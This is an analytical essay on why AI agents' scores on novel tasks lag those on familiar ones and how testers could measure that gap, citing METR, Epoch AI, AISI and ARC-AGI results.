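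Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that this is a general problem with S-shaped curves. Early data contain much more information about the growth rate than about the ceiling. In one of their examples, growth doesn't slow until the curve is halfway to its ceiling, so the ceiling couldn't be estimated from the first half even with unlimited, perfectly accurate data. When people fit S-shaped curves to early data, they tend to find a turning point close to the present and a ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasters have used this method for decades to predict an imminent peak in world oil production, but production has kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound.

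Something similar happened with AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 9, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for models released up to November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling was probably below five hours. Eleven days after the paper, METR first published a result for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is about 12 hours.

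Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile too, not as a forecast of their own. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports their argument. It fits four trend shapes to METR's data, including one with a ceiling, and all four fit about equally well. Models reach a time horizon of one month around September 2028 with steady exponential growth and around November 2027 with one form of accelerating growth. With the ceiling, they almost never reach it.

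Early scores aren't enough to settle the matter, so a forecaster has to ask what is causing the gap. It has at least four possible causes, and several may apply at once.

### A lasting limit

If the gap grows, agents may lack something that discovery requires and that current training methods won't provide. Criminals could then use agents to spread and speed up known attacks but not to invent new ones, and defenders who blocked those known attacks would be safe for a long time. In AI research, agents would run experiments while people chose the direction. Progress could still speed up considerably at first, then slow as useful combinations of existing ideas became scarce.

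A sudden jump would be unlikely with current methods, but a new method could cause one. Ge and colleagues model AI ability as the product of separate technologies, each of which eventually levels off, with growth continuing as long as a new technology takes over from the last. The first ARC-AGI puzzles looked like a lasting limit for about five years, until developers trained models to reason before answering. So even a forecaster who is sure that today's methods have hit a limit must estimate how soon someone will find a better one.

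The best evidence for a limit would be flat scores on novel tasks over several generations of models, when people can do the tasks and the agents have good harnesses and large budgets. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term *stagnation* when the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still have room to improve. They warn that later advances may end the stagnation.

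A flat score can also come from a faulty test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, better models won't score higher on it.

### A delay

If performance on novel tasks simply lags behind performance on familiar ones, the familiar score is an early warning. If the lag is a year and agents can complete half of a set of standard attacks today, defenders have about a year before agents can complete half of a comparable set of unusual attacks. Similarly, agents that are good at running experiments today would be good at choosing them in a year. It could happen sooner, because faster research would shorten the lag. If the pace of progress doubled, the lag would be six months.

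In this case, anyone who watches only the novel tasks will think they see a jump, although the underlying trend has none. In the model, the score on novel tasks rises by less than 2 points in one year and by 48 in the next.

If the lag between familiar and novel tasks is the same at every score, a delay is the most likely explanation. In the model with a delay, the lag is always 12 months. In the model with a ceiling, it is 12.4 months at a score of 5%, 12.9 at 10%, 14.6 at 20% and 16.5 at 25%, and scores on novel tasks never quite reach 30%. A lag that lengthens as scores rise is a warning sign of a ceiling that appears well before scores level off.

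The closest evidence is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. That result is more consistent with agents lagging on messy tasks than with their reaching a limit, though none of the tasks was very messy.

A lag that has been steady so far may not stay steady. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. The team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because it solved nearly everything in the test.

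### Training aimed at familiar tasks

Developers train models on tasks like those in well-known tests, sometimes unintentionally. Scores on such tasks then rise faster than general ability, so the gap grows even if agents keep improving on novel tasks as quickly as before.

*How far behind are open models* suggests that this happens. It compares *open models*, whose weights anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models on 17 tests, and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers of open models train more directly for the public tests or don't fully remove test problems from their training data. But testers often run open models through outside companies to keep private problems secret, and faulty set-ups at those companies may make the models look worse than they are.

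The risk of misuse depends on what the agents have practised. An agent trained on thousands of standard hacking exercises can break into badly protected systems, so its high score reflects a real risk to those systems, but the score is a poor guide to how the agent would do against targets unlike the exercises. Tests with clearly specified tasks would overstate how much agents help with AI research.

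A sudden jump is quite likely, because developers can apply the same training to a new type of task as soon as they care about it. Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles probably rose partly for this reason. But such a jump may be confined to one type of test.

Testers can check for this kind of training by writing new tasks of the familiar type and keeping them private. If a model does much worse on these than on equally hard published tasks, its score on familiar tasks was inflated.

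### Poor elicitation

The model may be capable of the novel tasks but held back by its harness, instructions or token budget. A fixed budget may hold newer models back the most, which would widen the gap if novel tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI did not sort these tasks by novelty.

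For misuse, this is the most worrying explanation, because the dangerous ability already exists and an attacker only has to pay for more computing or build a better harness. AI companies, which know their own models best, may also be getting more help with research than public tests suggest. Performance could jump at any time without a new model. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

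Poor elicitation is also the easiest explanation to test. The tester keeps the same model, improves the harness or raises the budget, and checks whether the novel score rises more than the familiar one. That takes days or weeks, while writing new tasks of the familiar type might take months. Distinguishing a delay from a lasting limit can take years, so it makes sense to rule out poor elicitation and narrow training first.

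### Harder tests reopen the gap

The gap can also grow because testers switch to a harder test once models have solved the old one. Suppose a model scores 98% on familiar tasks and 90% on novel ones, a gap of 8 points. If testers then replace the novel tasks with harder ones, on which the model scores 1%, the gap grows to 97 points, although the model hasn't changed.

Test designers do this on purpose, and for good reasons. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, since a test that starts at 80% has little room to measure improvement. ARC Prize likewise designs each version of ARC-AGI to go beyond what current models can do, so the release of ARC-AGI-4 will probably reopen the gap. Even very hard tests don't last long. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think once held the record on the hardest tier of FrontierMath with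 10%, while OpenAI now reports 98% for Astra. (Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.)

How long each gap stays open is therefore more informative. AI took about five years to pass 50% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, less than a year on the second set, and six months on the games. These times should not have fallen so much if the gap reflected one lasting limit. They fell partly because companies now spend far more and focus more on these tests, so the times don't measure progress in the models alone.

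### A better measurement

A good measurement of the gap would pair each familiar task with a novel one that takes human experts equally long. Experts also work faster on patterns they know, so the familiar task in a pair will usually need more steps. A gap on such pairs would show how much more an agent depends on familiar patterns than an expert does, which is more useful than knowing that unfamiliar tasks are harder.

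Good measurements of how long tasks take people are expensive, though. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). But METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for most of the others.

Counting only successes can also make novel tasks look easier than they are. If ten people try a task, two finish in an hour and eight give up, its recorded time is one hour, the same as for a task that all ten finish in an hour. Paired tasks should therefore match in the share of people who succeed as well as in time. Many pairs are also needed. With 100 pairs and agent success rates of 60% and 40%, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 14 points either way.

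Someone should label the tasks as familiar or novel before any agent attempts them. Otherwise researchers can end up calling whatever the agents failed "unusual", which may have happened in the DeepRed study. Labelling in advance is hard, however, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. The people who wrote the problems rated each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compares these ratings with the model's results:

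| Rating | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Precision | −0.24 |
| Background knowledge | −0.22 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

Ratings of how much creativity a problem needed barely predicted failure. Either creativity made little difference to this model's performance, or the ratings were poor. Epoch AI points out that the technique a problem needs is often somewhere in the literature, even when the problem's author doesn't know it. Labels would be more reliable if several people made them independently, after a search for similar solutions, and published how often they agreed. Epoch AI also says that nobody can know beforehand which open problems need new theory. Testers should therefore give open problems a second label, based on the solutions, and report it separately from the first.

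The tasks must also be new and private. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests stop separating the top models about as often as public ones do, but only 4 of the 60 tests they studied were private. The tasks should also be hidden from AI developers. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and had access to the statements and solutions of 30 of the 50 problems in the original top tier.

Writing a new batch of tasks every year would keep them novel, but scores might then change because the new batch is harder or easier. Testers could correct for this by running last year's models on this year's tasks, which those models can't have seen in training. Companies sometimes withdraw old models, so the models they rerun should include some open-weight ones.

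Testers should run every model in at least two harnesses, a simple one that is the same for all models and the one its developer recommends. They should also keep raising the budget until the score on novel tasks stops improving. AISI calls the budget needed for this the "minimum informative budget" and is trying to work out how large it has to be. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, testers should report it as a lower bound.

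Finally, testers should report the lag at several scores as well as the difference in points. *How far behind are open models* reports the lag between open and closed models at every 5% step in score, and the same method would work here.

The results should also include steps that no model has yet reached on novel tasks, recorded as "at least 14 months", for example. Leaving them out would hide the longest lags, the ones that would reveal a ceiling. Reporting a separate lag for each field would also help, because lags can differ a lot. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind closed ones in general capability, or 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking in October.
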